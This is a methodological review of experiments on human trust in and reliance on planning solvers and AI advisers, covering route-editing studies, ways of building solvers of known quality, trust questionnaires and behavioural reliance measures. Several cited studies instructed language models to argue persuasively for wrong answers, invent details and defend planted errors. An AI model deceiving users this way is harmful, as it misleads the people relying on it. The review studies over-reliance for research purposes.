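Both editing modes kept a bar chart of the versions a participant had tried. Red bars marked versions that broke a time window, and clicking a bar restored that version. Participants had up to five minutes for each plan. Ten people worked in each mode, which is a small sample for comparing the two.

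The table shows which solvers people told apart in their ratings of overall trust. The figures in brackets are the differences in trust, measured in standard errors, so larger figures are stronger evidence.

| Comparison | No interaction | Manual editing | Editing with button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good solver trusted more than medium | No (0.9) | Yes (2.7) | Yes (6.4) |
| Good solver trusted more than poor | Yes (4.1) | Yes (6.9) | Yes (9.9) |
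| Medium solver trusted more than poor | Yes (3.2) | Yes (4.2) | Yes (3.5) |

People could recognise a plan that was 30% too long by looking at it, but they needed to edit the plans to tell the good solver apart from the medium one, whose plans were 15% too long. In the no-interaction mode, 5 of the 10 participants trusted the medium solver more than the good one, which is what guessing would produce. Nobody did so in the mode with the button.

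People who had the button trusted the good solver more (p = 0.04) and the medium solver less (p = 0.05) than people who could not edit. Their trust in the poor solver was not clearly different, presumably because people already thought little of it. Trust ratings from people who edited manually fell between those of the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either for any solver. The study therefore supports editing with the button more strongly than editing without it.

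Trust in the medium solver fell, so a liking for controls doesn't explain the results by itself. Liu's thesis mentions earlier research on an "illusion of control", in which people trusted a system more when it gave them more to adjust. That effect would have raised trust in all three solvers.

Some of the benefit of editing may have come from looking at the plans for longer, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Non-experts spent significantly longer on the plans when they could edit them. Without editing, they spent less time than the experts did and made up four of the five people who trusted the medium solver more than the good one. A further group that had to study each plan for a fixed time without editing it would help to separate the effect of time from the effect of editing.

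### Why failing to improve a plan is evidence

In interviews, participants said they had tried to beat the solver and trusted it more when they couldn't. The number of plans they shortened is consistent with this account.

| | Manual editing | Editing with button |
|---|---|---|
| Good solver | None | One plan in the whole group |
| Medium solver | 2.4 of 6 plans on average | 3 of 6 plans |
| Poor solver | 3.6 of 6 plans on average | 5 of 6 plans |

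Failing to find a shorter plan is evidence for the solver, though not proof, because failure is more likely when the plan is good. Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence:

odds after a failure = odds before × (chance of failing if the solver is good / chance of failing if it is medium)

Suppose, based on the rates from manual editing, that people can improve 40% of the medium solver's plans and none of the good solver's. An attempt to improve a plan then fails 60% of the time with the medium solver and every time with the good one, so each failure multiplies the odds that the solver is good by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If the two solvers seemed equally likely at first, a single failure is weak evidence, raising the chance of the good one only from 50% to 63%. Six failures in a row multiply the odds by about 21, which raises the chance to 95%.

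This calculation assumes that the six attempts are independent, but they may not be, because some people are better than others at improving routes. If half of all users can never improve a plan and the other half improve 80% of medium plans, the average is still 40%, but a medium solver's six plans will all survive about half the time. Six failed attempts then multiply the odds by only 2, since the user may have been unable to improve any plan.

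Failing to improve a plan is therefore stronger evidence when people are better at finding improvements, which may be why the button helped. If people can improve half of the medium solver's plans, as they did with the button, and only 1 in 60 of the good solver's, then six independent failures multiply the odds by about 58 instead of 21. The training exercise may also have helped by giving participants practice at building a plan.

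A successful edit is stronger evidence than a failed one, but it doesn't reveal how much better the best plan is. In the mode with the button, people who improved one of the medium solver's plans shortened it by 7.7% on average. That would cut a 115 km plan to about 106 km, when a 100 km plan existed. For the poor solver, the average improvement was 10.5%, which would cut a 130 km plan to about 116 km. Someone who stopped there would know the solver had fallen short but would probably underestimate by how much.

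The test also depends on measuring the result of each edit. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 people could ask a language model to rewrite its plan from a chosen step, but they were given no measure of whether the new version was better. They judged 1.38 of 2 plans correctly on average, compared with 1.52 when the same model was used without rewriting. That difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign that asking for rewrites helped people judge the plans.

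### What the re-optimise button can't check

The button greys out when no reordering of an electrician's visits would shorten the route. The computer checks this by trying every order. With 15 customers and 4 electricians, an electrician has about four visits, which have only 24 possible orders.

However, the button never moves a customer from one electrician to another. Suppose two customers live next door to each other 10 km east of the depot and two more live next door to each other 10 km west. If a plan gives each electrician one customer on each side, each drives 40 km. No reordering can shorten either route, so both buttons are grey. If one electrician took both eastern customers and the other took both western ones, each would drive 20 km, and the total would fall from 80 km to 40 km.

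Mathematicians call the first plan a local optimum, meaning that no small change of a certain kind improves it. A row of grey buttons shows that a plan is locally optimal, but a user could easily take it to mean that the plan is the best possible. According to Liu's thesis, a button also turns grey when a route breaks a time window, so a grey button can mean either that the route can't be shortened or that it doesn't work.

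Participants had to drag customers between electricians themselves to find improvements that the button couldn't. They seem to have done so often, since the button accounted for an average of only 0.7 of the medium solver's three improved plans. The button may have helped mainly by settling the order of visits quickly, which left people free to try different assignments.

### Limitations

Liu and colleagues point out that their participants lost nothing by trusting a bad plan. The participants' ratings may therefore differ from those of a dispatcher whose firm pays for the fuel. They also note that their groups were small, that they tested only one kind of problem, and that participants reported their own expertise. Their definition of an expert combined knowledge of optimisation with knowledge of routing, but separating the two made little difference to the results.

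Both studies recorded only what people thought of the solvers. Nobody had to decide whether to send a plan out, so the results concern trust rather than reliance. Each solver was also always the same percentage worse than the best plan, whereas a real solver may do well on small problems and badly on large ones. With a real solver, a user who has seen six easy plans pass every test could be too confident about the seventh.

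The researchers recommend editing for cases in which users know the subject and can compare two answers by a clear measure. They expect it to work less well when several goals compete. For example, a dispatcher who also has to share work fairly between electricians could shorten a plan by 5 km but make it less fair, and the distance alone would not show which version was better. The researchers also doubt that editing would help people judge most machine-learning systems. Someone can change a predicted diagnosis from one disease to another, but no number on the screen will show whether the new answer is closer to the truth.

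## Building solvers whose quality is known

Liu and colleagues knew that one solver's plans were 30% too long because they had deliberately made them that way. Researchers testing people's trust in a fact-checker or a language model also need to know how good its output is, and how they establish that limits what the experiment can detect.

### What counts as quality

The natural measure of a route plan's quality is how much longer it is than the best known plan. This measure suits problems where no plan is simply right or wrong, and it lets an experimenter make a solver slightly or much worse. But the best known plan may not be the best possible one. When a participant beat Liu and colleagues' good solver by 3.8%, a plan labelled 15% too long was really about 20% too long.

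The usual measure of quality for exam answers or factual claims is the share that are correct. This is easy to explain, but it counts all errors equally. Two routing programs might each return 90 good plans in 100, but each bad plan from the first wastes ten minutes, while each bad plan from the second leaves out a customer.

The size of an error also affects whether people notice it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 29% of ratings that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. If researchers record only whether each output was right, and not how large each error was, they can't tell whether low detection means that the interaction mode failed or that the errors were small.

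Experts and users can also have different ideas of quality. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) found no evidence that people considered chatbot answers more actionable when experts had rated them perfect. People may have missed the difference, or the experts may have graded something other than actionability. Participants need to know which kind of quality they are judging.

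### Real, degraded or staged output

A real system makes the errors that users will encounter, but the experimenter can't choose how many there are or where they occur. Degrading a system's output, as Liu and colleagues did, lets the experimenter control the size of the errors. Staging gives even more control, because the experimenter writes the outputs or has someone else produce them to specification.

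Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used a language model, GPT-4.5, as an adviser and told it which answer to argue for. Students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with the model. In the first four discussions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The same model wrote all the messages, so differences in fluency between models could not explain the results.

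Staged errors can be more obvious than real ones, because the model struggled to defend some of the false answers coherently. In the first discussion, before it had a track record, it persuaded 84% of the students who disagreed with it when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. Staged errors can also be less obvious, because the model was told to be as persuasive as possible and allowed to make things up. A model that errs by accident has no such instructions, although *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) argues that plausible language conceals its errors too.

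It also matters which tasks the errors fall on. A real system probably makes more mistakes on hard problems, where its users are also weak, whereas errors planted at random will often fall on easy ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes an experiment that varies both the number of errors (one, three or five) and the difficulty of the tasks they fall on. The researchers predicted that errors on easy tasks would put people off more because they are more surprising.

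A good compromise is to select from real outputs. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, sorted an AI's real guesses into right and wrong ones, then drew from both groups to make advisers that were 20%, 40% and 60% accurate. The errors were natural, but each adviser had its own set of problems, so one set could be harder than another. An experimenter can avoid this by running a model repeatedly until each problem has both a right and a wrong answer, then varying which answer each participant sees. If an experiment has to rely on staged errors, a pilot group can judge them mixed with real ones to check that people catch both at a similar rate.

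### How far apart to set the levels

People can recognise a very bad solver in almost any interaction mode. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers that were 3%, 76% and 97% accurate. People's behaviour showed more trust in every version of a more accurate classifier than in any version of a less accurate one. When accuracy differs this much, a better interaction mode can do little to help people tell good solvers from bad ones.

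The invented figures below give the share of people who trust the better of two solvers more.

| Difference between solvers | Answer only | Answer with editing |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 97% | 98% |
| Moderate | 60% | 85% |
| Almost none | 50% | 51% |

An experimenter who tested only the top or bottom row would conclude that editing is useless. The most informative gap between solvers is one where people who see only the answer do slightly better than guessing, and experimenters can find it with a pilot study. Using three solvers instead of two also protects against a badly chosen gap, as the medium solver did in Liu and colleagues' second study.

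When participants see only a few outputs from each solver, the worse solver can match or beat the better one by chance. Suppose one solver is 60% accurate, another is 40% accurate, and each participant sees five random answers from each. For about 37% of participants, the worse solver will get at least as many right as the better one. Bhattacharya and colleagues prevented this by fixing the number of right answers in each set.

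An experimenter who uses a stronger and a weaker language model for two levels of quality should grade both on the questions participants will see, because a model's general reputation is a poor guide to how people will judge its answers. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), human raters tended to prefer GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, a later model that does better on most benchmarks. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o was wordier and less engaging.

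In a much larger comparison, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models and can pick one, call a tie or say that both are bad. None of the models changed between May 2023 and August 2024. When voters picked a winner and the models' ratings differed by at least 20 points, they chose the higher-rated model 67% of the time. That is the rate expected from a gap of about 120 points, on a scale where 400 points means odds of ten to one. However, the ratings come from the votes themselves, so a higher-rated model is one that people usually prefer. The 67% therefore shows how consistent people's preferences are, but is weak evidence of whether they notice which model is correct.

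The same votes show that voters' standards rise over time. For a given pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes grew by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, the stronger model's share of wins stayed flat. An experimenter who tests a good solver one year and a poor one the next could therefore mistake rising standards for a difference in quality. Testing all the solvers in the same period is safer.

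### How many outputs should be wrong

Suppose one solver gives a wrong output in 2 of 100 cases and another in 30 of 100. The table shows what happens if a user checks both as accurately as the experts in *EduPanel*, who caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

| Per 100 outputs | 2 wrong | 30 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 0.9 | 13.2 |
| Right outputs rejected | 9.8 | 7.0 |
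| Share of rejections that are justified | 8% | 65% |
| Correct decisions with checking | 89 | 76 |
| Correct decisions if the user accepts everything | 98 | 70 |

The same checking that improves results with the poorer solver worsens them with the better one, unless a second review can recover the correct outputs that the user rejected. In practice, the user would probably catch even fewer of the rare errors. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) cites well-documented findings that people get worse at detecting a signal as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer.

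A high error rate reduces the number of outputs each person must judge. To see 20 wrong outputs, a person must judge about 67 outputs at a 30% error rate and 1,000 at 2%. But frequent errors make people more careful, so a study in which half the answers are wrong may overstate how vigilant people would be with a good solver. If the real error rate is low, it is better to show each person few errors and recruit more people. For example, 200 people who each see two wrong outputs in 100 provide 400 judgements of wrong outputs, which is enough to estimate the group's over-reliance but not any one person's.

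### Errors in the ground truth

The answer key can be wrong too. Suppose a solver gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and people accept 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The true over-reliance rate is 30%. Now suppose 5% of the labels in the answer key are wrong, at random.

- Of the 100 wrong answers, 95 keep the label "wrong". People accept 28.5 of them.
- Of the 900 right answers, 45 get the label "wrong". People accept 40.5 of them.
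- The key therefore counts 140 answers as wrong, and people accepted 69 of these.

The measured over-reliance rate is 69/140, or 49%. People were right to accept most of the mislabelled answers, but accepting them counts as over-reliance. The measured under-reliance rate rises only from 10% to 10.3%, because few wrong answers are labelled "right" compared with the 855 answers that are correctly labelled "right".

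The distortion is worse for better solvers.

| Share of answers that are wrong | True over-reliance | Measured with 5% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 33% |
| 30% | 30% | 37% |
| 10% | 30% | 49% |
| 2% | 30% | 73% |

This could make a good solver appear to cause over-reliance when people treat its errors just as they treat anyone else's.

Experts can estimate the key's error rate by relabeling a sample of answers without seeing the original labels. They should concentrate on the answers marked wrong in the key, because 45 of those 140 (32%) are actually right. A random sample of all the answers would show an error rate of about 5%, which would look reassuring despite the much higher rate among answers marked wrong. Even careful projects tolerate some error. For example, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, required at least 90%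 label accuracy when they chose datasets.

The example assumes that label errors are random. If the people who wrote the answer key made the same mistakes as the solver, some wrong answers that participants accepted would count as correct, and the experiment could miss over-reliance. Tasks with a recorded outcome, such as which contestant on a game show was lying, mostly avoid this problem.

### Whether to state the solver's accuracy

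If an experiment tests whether an interaction mode helps people discover a solver's quality, telling participants the solver's accuracy reveals much of what they are supposed to discover. But if real users will see an accuracy figure, the experiment should show one too, ideally to only some participants.

Bhattacharya and colleagues did this with transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American game show from the 1950s. Three contestants claimed to be the same person, and only the real one had to answer questions truthfully. The 545 participants each read five transcripts and guessed who was real. They then saw an AI's guesses and could keep their own or switch. They earned $3 if their final guess on one randomly chosen transcript was correct. About half the participants learned how many of the AI's five guesses were correct.

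| AI's accuracy | Stated? | Own accuracy | Switched to AI's guess | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 30% | 22% | 25% |
| 20% | Yes | 25% | 14% | 25% |
| 40% | No | 40% | 24% | 38% |
| 40% | Yes | 42% | 17% | 44% |
| 60% | No | 37% | 25% | 48% |
| 60% | Yes | 36% | 23% | 46% |

People who did not know the AI's accuracy switched to the worst AI's guesses about as often as to the best one's. On average, they thought their AI had got about three of the five right, whichever AI they had. Only the best one had done that well, which may be why stating its accuracy made little difference. Stating the accuracy of the other two made people switch less.

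It is less clear whether knowing an AI's accuracy helped people to be more accurate themselves. With the 20% AI, people who did not know its accuracy became almost five percentage points less accurate after using it, while those who knew lost almost nothing. But those who knew had started lower, and both groups finished at 25%. Comparisons between the AIs are even weaker evidence, because each AI had a different set of transcripts, and people found the 20% AI's set the hardest even before they saw its guesses.

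An accuracy of 20% is also an odd level to include, since random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Someone who knew the figure should have treated the AI's choice as evidence against that contestant, but people switched to its guess in 14% of cases.

Stated accuracy can also change trust when the output stays the same. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked people to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. After each prediction, participants saw a model's prediction and could change their own. The researchers built four models that were 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% accurate on a test set, then chose 40 cases on which all four made the same predictions. This let them truthfully tell participants different accuracies while showing everyone the same output.

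In the first experiment, 1,994 people saw 20 cases, then a screen showing their own score and the model's, which was always 80%, and then 20 more cases. Before that screen, people told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than people told 60% or 70%, or given no figure. Stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in how often people who had disagreed with the model switched to its prediction before the screen, and 1.4% afterward. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct prediction had no detectable effect.

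In a second experiment, 757 people were told that the model's accuracy was 60% or 90%, then saw it score 55% or 100% on the first 20 cases. The stated accuracy still had an effect after people had seen a score of 100%, but no detectable effect after a score of 55%. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, tested the effect of the observed score directly. The model scored 55%, 80% or 100% in the first half, and everyone saw the same predictions in the second half. People switched to the model more often when it had scored better, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. Stated accuracy also had an effect, even after a score of 55%, perhaps because the two stated figures were further apart than in the second experiment.

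People seem to have compared the model's score with their own. In the first experiment, they followed the model more after seeing that it had scored 80%, even if they had been told to expect 95%. Only 3.4% of them had matched its score. Yin and colleagues suggest asking people to try a task themselves before they use a model, so that they can tell how good its score is. They also warn that a score on a few cases may be a poor guide to a model's usual accuracy.

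Later work suggests that stated accuracy has a modest effect on behaviour. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that it explained 3.5% of the variation in reported trust, but only 0.8% of the variation in switching. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies could help people understand an accuracy figure without necessarily improving how they relied on the system. Stating a system's accuracy can also raise trust when it shouldn't. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people judging whether text was deceptive trusted a machine more when told it was 50% accurate than when told nothing. Explaining the figure as a frequency almost removed the effect.

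Participants in Yin's experiments saw the model's score on a screen. Jones and colleagues tested what happens when nobody tells people how well the adviser has done. The table shows how often the model persuaded people in the fifth discussion, where it always disagreed with them.

| Model's record in the first four discussions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| *Experiments 1 and 2: a question people felt unsure about* | | |
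| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| *Experiment 3: a question people had confidently got right* | | |
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

When people got feedback after each discussion, they relied less on a model with a bad record. Without feedback, the model's record made no clear difference to how much they relied on it, although people in Experiment 2 did rate the always-correct model as making fewer errors. Feedback could also mislead people. In Experiment 3, the model argued for a wrong answer in the last discussion, and a perfect record helped it persuade two-thirds of people to abandon a correct answer they had been confident about.

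Feedback therefore affects what an experiment on interaction modes measures. If participants see the correct answer after each case, they can judge the solver by counting how often it is right, whatever the mode. An experiment meant to apply to users who get no such feedback, like the dispatcher, should withhold the correct answers until the end.

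## Recording trust and reliance

Once an experimenter knows how good each output is, she needs to record both what people think of it and what they do with it, because neither reliably predicts the other.

### Trust questionnaires

The most widely used trust questionnaire is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. They grouped words that people link with trust in machines and drew the items from those groups. People rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust, such as "The system is dependable", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Jian and her co-authors saw trust and distrust as opposite ends of one line, so many researchers reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12.

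Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested whether this scale works for AI, as well as a newer scale by Hoffman and colleagues, which has eight items written for AI and runs from 1 to 5. Each of 1,485 people in the US watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One system worked well and the other failed. The failing chatbot answered that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian.

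| Average score | Good chatbot | Failing chatbot | Good car | Failing car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jian scale, trust items (1–7) | 4.53 | 1.78 | 4.13 | 1.86 |
| Jian scale, distrust items (1–7) | 2.13 | 4.60 | 2.63 | 4.69 |
| Hoffman scale (1–5) | 3.55 | 1.73 | 3.14 | 1.65 |

Both scales separated the good systems from the failing ones. The researchers then tested whether a single underlying attitude could explain the correlations among people's answers. It roughly could for the Hoffman scale, which scored 0.073 on an index of misfit that should be below 0.06. The Jian scale scored 0.157. A model with trust and distrust as separate attitudes fit the Jian scale better, but even after the researchers dropped two items, the fit was inadequate for three of the four videos.

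Scharowski and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report separate trust and distrust scores and never to combine them. Their example is a person who has learned that a chatbot writes good poems but invents scientific references. That person could score high on both trust and distrust. Averaging the two scores would put them near the middle, along with people who have no opinion.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study led by Australia's science agency, CSIRO, found similar results but made a different recommendation. Across four experiments, 902 people read short descriptions of AI systems that performed well or badly, or that treated users fairly or unfairly. Their answers to the Jian scale again split into trust and distrust. The researchers note that the wording could have caused the split, if people respond differently to negative statements, and they accept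 a single average because the scale's 12 items were highly consistent. Neither study settles the question. Reporting the two scores separately is safer because it keeps information that the average loses, and readers can still calculate the average.

The CSIRO team also offers a three-item version for experiments that measure trust repeatedly. People rate how confident they are in the AI, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. This short version predicted people's stated intention to follow the AI about as well as the full scale did, but the team did not test it against people's behavior. It also can't measure distrust separately, because it has no negative items.

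Many researchers instead write a single question of their own, such as "How much do you trust this system?" This interrupts people less, but the experimenter can't check the answer against other items, and results are hard to compare across studies. A single question is more useful when the answer is in the same units as the measure of the solver's quality, as when Ana and Ben estimated how many plans in 100 would be good.

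Participants in these validation studies watched or read about the systems but did not use them, and the differences between the systems were large and obvious. A questionnaire can detect the difference between a chatbot that can name the colour of the sky and one that can't, and still miss the difference between a good route plan and one that is 15% too long.

### How a pleasant interface can raise ratings

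Answers to a questionnaire can also depend on things unrelated to quality. In the validation experiment, people in a better mood after a video reported more trust, with a correlation of 0.40 for the Jian trust items and 0.37 for the Hoffman scale. Some of this correlation is reasonable, because a car that nearly hits someone should upset people and lower their trust. But a designer can improve people's mood without improving the solver. On Buell and Norton's simulated travel website, people rated the service more highly when they could watch it searching, even though the results were identical.

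The invented figures below compare two screens that present the same answers, half of them right.

| | Plain screen | Attractive screen |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, out of 7 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Right answers accepted | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60% | 70% |
| Correct decisions | 60% | 60% |

With the attractive screen, people accept both good and poor answers ten percentage points more often, so they make as many correct decisions as before. An experimenter who recorded only the rating, or only the total number of acceptances, would think the attractive screen had helped.

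### Records of behaviour

**Acceptance**, the simplest record of reliance, is how often a person's final answer matches the solver's. A match does not show that the solver influenced the person, who might have given the same answer alone.

**Switching** deals with this by counting only cases in which the person first disagreed with the solver, and measuring how often they changed to its answer. Suppose one person disagrees with the solver on 10 questions in 100 and switches on 5 of them, while another disagrees on 60 and switches on 30. Both switch in half of their disagreements, but the first person's final answers match the solver's on 95 questions and the second's on 70. The first person's switching rate is also much less certain, because it is based on only 10 decisions.

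**Weight on advice**, which Logg and her co-authors used in their weight-guessing experiment, records partial changes to numerical answers. It is unreliable when the first guess is close to the advice. Someone who guesses 160 pounds, sees advice of 163 and changes to 166 gets a weight of 2, and someone whose first guess is exactly 163 has an undefined weight, because the formula divides by zero. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) prints the formula upside down, so a person who moves a quarter of the way towards the advice would score 4 instead of 0.25.

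**Delegation** records trust in the solver as a whole. Dietvorst and his co-authors measured it by asking people whether their bonus should depend on their own forecasts or the model's. The bonus gives people a reason to answer honestly, but each person makes only one choice, which doesn't show how strong their preference was.

**Willingness to pay** gives a finer measure. Suppose a right answer earns $1, and a participant is right 60% of the time alone while the solver is right 80% of the time. Replacing the participant's answer with the solver's is worth 20 cents on average. The experimenter asks for the highest price the participant would pay, draws a price at random, and sells the solver's answer at the drawn price unless that price exceeds the participant's limit. Participants do best by naming what they think the answer is worth, because a higher limit risks overpaying and a lower one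 risks missing a worthwhile purchase. An offer of 35 cents suggests that the participant overrates the solver or underrates their own ability. It could also mean that they would pay to avoid the work.

**Time spent checking** can show whether people examined an output before accepting it. But people may be quick because they are skilled or careless, and slow because they are careful, confused or interrupted. The times are easier to interpret if the experimenter also records what people did, such as opening a source or testing a change to the plan.

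### Answering before or after seeing the advice

To record switching or weight on advice, an experimenter needs a sequential protocol, in which people answer, see the solver's output and then answer again. In a concurrent protocol, they see the problem and the output together and answer once.

The concurrent protocol is closer to how most people use solvers. A dispatcher, for example, doesn't plan the day's routes by hand before opening the software. But the protocol can't separate agreement from reliance. Someone whose answers match the solver's on 85 questions in 100 might have matched on 80 without seeing its answers, or on only 40.

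A separate group that works without the solver provides part of the missing information. Suppose this group gets 60% of answers right and the group with the solver gets 65%. The solver has helped overall, but it might have corrected 5% of answers and made none wrong, or corrected 15% and made 10% wrong. A sequential protocol records each person's answer before and after the advice, so it shows which of these happened.

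The drawback is that giving a first answer can change the second. People have to think about the problem before they see the advice, which is why some designers make them answer first to improve their judgement. They may also defend their first answer after seeing the advice. The protocol can therefore make people look less reliant on a solver than they would be at work. It can also make them look more reliant if they put little effort into a first answer they know they can change. Basing payment on either the first or the final answer, chosen at random, gives them a reason to take both seriously.

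An experimenter can measure the effect of answering first by randomly assigning half the participants to each protocol. If the two groups' final answers are equally accurate and match the solver's equally often, answering first probably made little difference.

### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments published since 2018 that used behaviour to measure whether people relied on AI appropriately. They found three ways of classifying what people did, which they call the traditional view (ten studies), the appropriateness view (ten) and the dominance view (two). The table shows how each view labels the eight possible outcomes of a sequential trial.

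| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | – | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
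| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | – | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | – | Beneficial reliance |

The traditional label depends only on the advice and the final answer, so researchers can apply it with either protocol. Its weakness is that it counts the top row as over-reliance, although the person was wrong before seeing any advice and the advice may have changed nothing. The appropriateness view excludes such cases and counts only those in which either the person or the AI, but not both, was right at first. The dominance view covers all eight cases and classifies them by whether the AI's influence did good or harm.

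The same word can mean opposite things in different papers. When a person drops a wrong answer for the AI's right one, this is appropriate reliance under the traditional view and "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view. Publishing the counts for all eight outcomes would let other researchers apply whichever view they prefer. When a question has more than two possible answers, even these counts miss some changes of answer, since a person who swaps one wrong answer for the AI's different wrong answer appears in the top row as if nothing had changed.

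Twenty of the 22 studies used a sequential protocol and four used a concurrent one, with some using both. Most of their evidence on reliance therefore comes from people who had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Participants were mostly novices in 20 of the studies, and seven studies simulated the AI. Thirteen studies reported over-reliance but only eight reported under-reliance, so a method that made people reject good advice could easily have looked successful.

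The reviewers found mixed results from attempts to improve reliance. They coded seven studies as showing a positive effect, five a negative effect and six no clear effect. The measures that helped included making people think before accepting an answer and offering a second opinion. Showing the AI's uncertainty had no clear effect, nor did explanations based on examples or on the features behind a prediction. These counts are a rough guide at best, because they weight small and large studies equally. The negative group also includes task difficulty and people's knowledge of the subject, which are conditions of an experiment more than attempts to improve reliance.

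### Over-reliance in logged actions

Most of these measures assume that people judge one output at a time. Someone working with a chatbot may ask ten questions, paste part of one reply and rewrite the rest, so there is no single moment of acceptance to record. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of over-reliance in the mouse and keyboard actions of 77 people from two universities.

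Participants had 15 minutes for each task. They ranked items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. They also summarised an article about sneezing and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot ran on GPT-4, with instructions to give a wrong ranking, 11 false details about the article and 20 about the trip, and to defend these errors if anyone objected. A browser extension logged actions such as scrolling, typing and pasting.

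The researchers scored over-reliance using people's work, not the logs alone. For the summary and the trip, the score was the share of planted errors that remained in a person's final work. For the ranking, the researchers compared how far people's rankings were from the experts' with the chatbot and without it. They then cut the logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar stretches, and looked for groups that came from people with high or low scores. Of 154 groups, 18 passed their checks and differed clearly from the rest.

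| Task | People who over-relied more | People who over-relied less |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Read the task first, pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
| Summary | Scrolled quickly and pasted long passages | Read the task first, then changed particular words |
| Ranking | Went back to the chatbot for each item, or questioned its answer and then gave in | Read its answer, then finished the ranking alone |

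Only nine participants questioned the chatbot and then gave in. One said they had discussed the reasons for a disagreement with the chatbot and that "it convinced me". A log that counted such discussion as checking would have classed this participant as careful, but arguing with a solver is a poor check when it will defend any answer.

The link between pasting and over-reliance is of limited use as evidence, because the chatbot's text contained the planted errors and anyone who pasted more of it was likely to end up with more of them. If the chatbot had usually been right, the same pasting might have been a sensible way to save time. Liu, Zhou and colleagues also warn that time pressure could produce these behaviours, and that they have too little data to predict over-reliance from a new person's actions. Over-reliance may not be a stable trait either, since they quote one participant as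 an example of high over-reliance in the ranking and low over-reliance in the summary. Logs are most useful for explaining how people reached a good or bad result that the experimenter has measured separately.

### Is trust the right thing to measure?

Benk and Sokol point out that many decisions have no agreed correct answer, and they argue against making calibrated trust the main goal of alignment between people and AI. They accept that goal for well-defined problems, but not for problems where people are still working out what they want and what they could do.

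Benk and Sokol argue that trusting an AI is only one way to handle uncertainty. They draw on Cass Sunstein and Edna Ullmann-Margalit's list of strategies for making decisions easier, which includes following a rule, taking small steps and delegating to someone else. Following an AI's advice is a form of delegating. The hiker at the fork could also wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask a more experienced hiker, but an experiment that allows only "accept" or "reject" can't record any of these. Benk and Sokol add that an AI can change what its user wants, which changes the standard for judging its advice. They would like AI to help people choose a strategy and set out their goals and options, as well as recommend an answer.

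The best reply is that researchers can keep calibration if they define it more precisely. Guo and colleagues did this in 2024 using decision theory. The experimenter specifies what each outcome is worth, works out how well an ideal decision-maker would do with the same information, and compares participants with that standard. Hullman and colleagues argued in 2025 that without such a standard, researchers can describe what people did but have little basis for calling it a mistake. Benk and Sokol respond that this approach works only after somebody has settled the goals and options.

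The reply works for route plans but is much weaker for career advice, because no experimenter can specify what each outcome is worth to the person asking. Even for well-defined tasks, the criticism suggests an easy improvement, which is to give participants an option besides accept or reject. Marcoccia and her co-authors learned a good deal by adding an "I don't know" option.

### A minimum set of records

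An experiment on whether people can judge a solver should record at least the following, alongside the true quality of each output.

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| What people do with each output: accept it, change it, reject it or look for other help | Shows reliance on good and bad outputs separately |
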